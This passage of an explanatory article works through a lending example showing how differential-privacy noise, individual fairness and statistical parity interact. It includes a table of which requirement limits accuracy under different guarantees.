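Group B's true approval rate is then 78.7%, which leaves a gap of 1.3 points. If noise lowers the count to 30 instead, the gap is 1.2 points in the other direction. An error of 10 is typical at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1, the typical error is 1, which leaves a gap of about 0.1 points.

For any error in this count,

parity gap = (error / group size) × (difference between the approval chances of high and low scorers in group B).

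The Lipschitz condition within group B limits the difference between high and low scorers' approval rates to 0.4, so individual fairness within the group also reduces the effect of privacy noise on parity. Without this condition, the most accurate rule that satisfies parity approves 100% of group B's high scorers and 37.5% of its low scorers. The same error of 10 would leave a parity gap of 3.3 points.

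Say and colleagues point out that a lender can enforce statistical parity using unlabelled data (records without outcomes), so it doesn't need repayment records for this step. It could use recent applicants' scores and groups, which may give it more people in group B to count, but it would have to protect their privacy too.

The model still does not satisfy individual fairness across groups. More data would bring the groups' approval rates closer together, but low scorers in group B would keep their advantage over low scorers in group A.

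Adjusting the metric can approximately satisfy all three requirements. Suppose the lender believes that the groups are really equal, so group B's low scorers get the adjusted score of 0.55 used earlier. With a noisy count of 50, this score becomes 0.533, and the 73.3% rate follows exactly from the Lipschitz condition for that score. Measured against the correct score of 0.55, the rule breaks the condition by 1.7 points, and the parity gap is 1.3 points.

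If the adjusted scores are right, the intended 75% rate gives 62.8% accuracy, compared with 60% for approving everyone. The model is then useful and approximately satisfies all three requirements. But this result depends entirely on the lender's belief about group B, and anyone who trusts the original scores will still see a violation of individual fairness.

### Which requirement is the obstacle

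The size of the gap the regulator permits determines whether the obstacle is privacy or the conflict between the two kinds of fairness. In the lending example, the earthmover distance between the groups is 12 points, so they count as close if the regulator permits a 15-point gap and as far apart if it permits only 5 points.

The table applies one rule to both groups and uses the original metric. "Certain" means training can never produce a model that breaks the limit, whatever the lender's file contains. "Probable" allows rare failures. The accuracy figures assume many records in the same proportions.

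| Groups | Guarantees | What holds together | Best accuracy | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Pure privacy, certain fairness | All three, in a nearly constant model | 59.3% | Privacy |
| Close | Approximate privacy, certain fairness | All three | 62.1% | Neither |
| Close | Either kind of privacy, probable fairness | All three | 62.1% | Neither |
| Far apart | Pure privacy, certain fairness | All three, in a nearly constant model | 58.2% | Both |
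| Far apart | Approximate privacy, certain fairness | All three, with less accuracy | 59.5% | Fairness conflict |
| Far apart | Either kind of privacy, probable fairness | All three, with less accuracy | 59.5% | Fairness conflict |
| Far apart, exact parity required | Any | All three, only in a constant classifier | 57.6% | Fairness conflict |

In the rows with pure privacy and certain fairness, Agarwal's theorem limits the difference between high and low scorers' chances to 15 or 5 points. If a lender knew that the gap between its groups would never exceed its current size, it would reach 62.1% with a 15-point limit and 59.5% with a 5-point limit, even under pure privacy.

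Strobel and Shokri describe the evidence that privacy and group fairness are incompatible as strong, but the table suggests that privacy is an obstacle only in two cases: in theory, when the lender must be certain of fairness on every possible file, and in practice, when it has too few records for its smallest group. If the lender has plenty of records and accepts a small chance of failure, most of the remaining loss comes from the conflict between individual and group fairness.

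A lender whose groups are far apart can recover some accuracy by requiring individual fairness only within each group. With a 5-point limit, it could approve all high scorers, 60% of group A's low scorers and 68.75% of group B's. Accuracy would rise from 59.5% to 61.8%, but the approval rate for low scorers would be almost 9 points higher in group B than in group A.

The bound by Mangold and colleagues gives a lender a partial test for a real model, where the answer can't be read from a table. It limits the difference in group fairness in both directions, so with enough records the best non-private model can't be much fairer to groups than the private one. If a lender with many records finds a wide gap between groups in its private model, removing the privacy noise is unlikely to help. The lender would have to change the fairness requirement, the metric or the model's objective.
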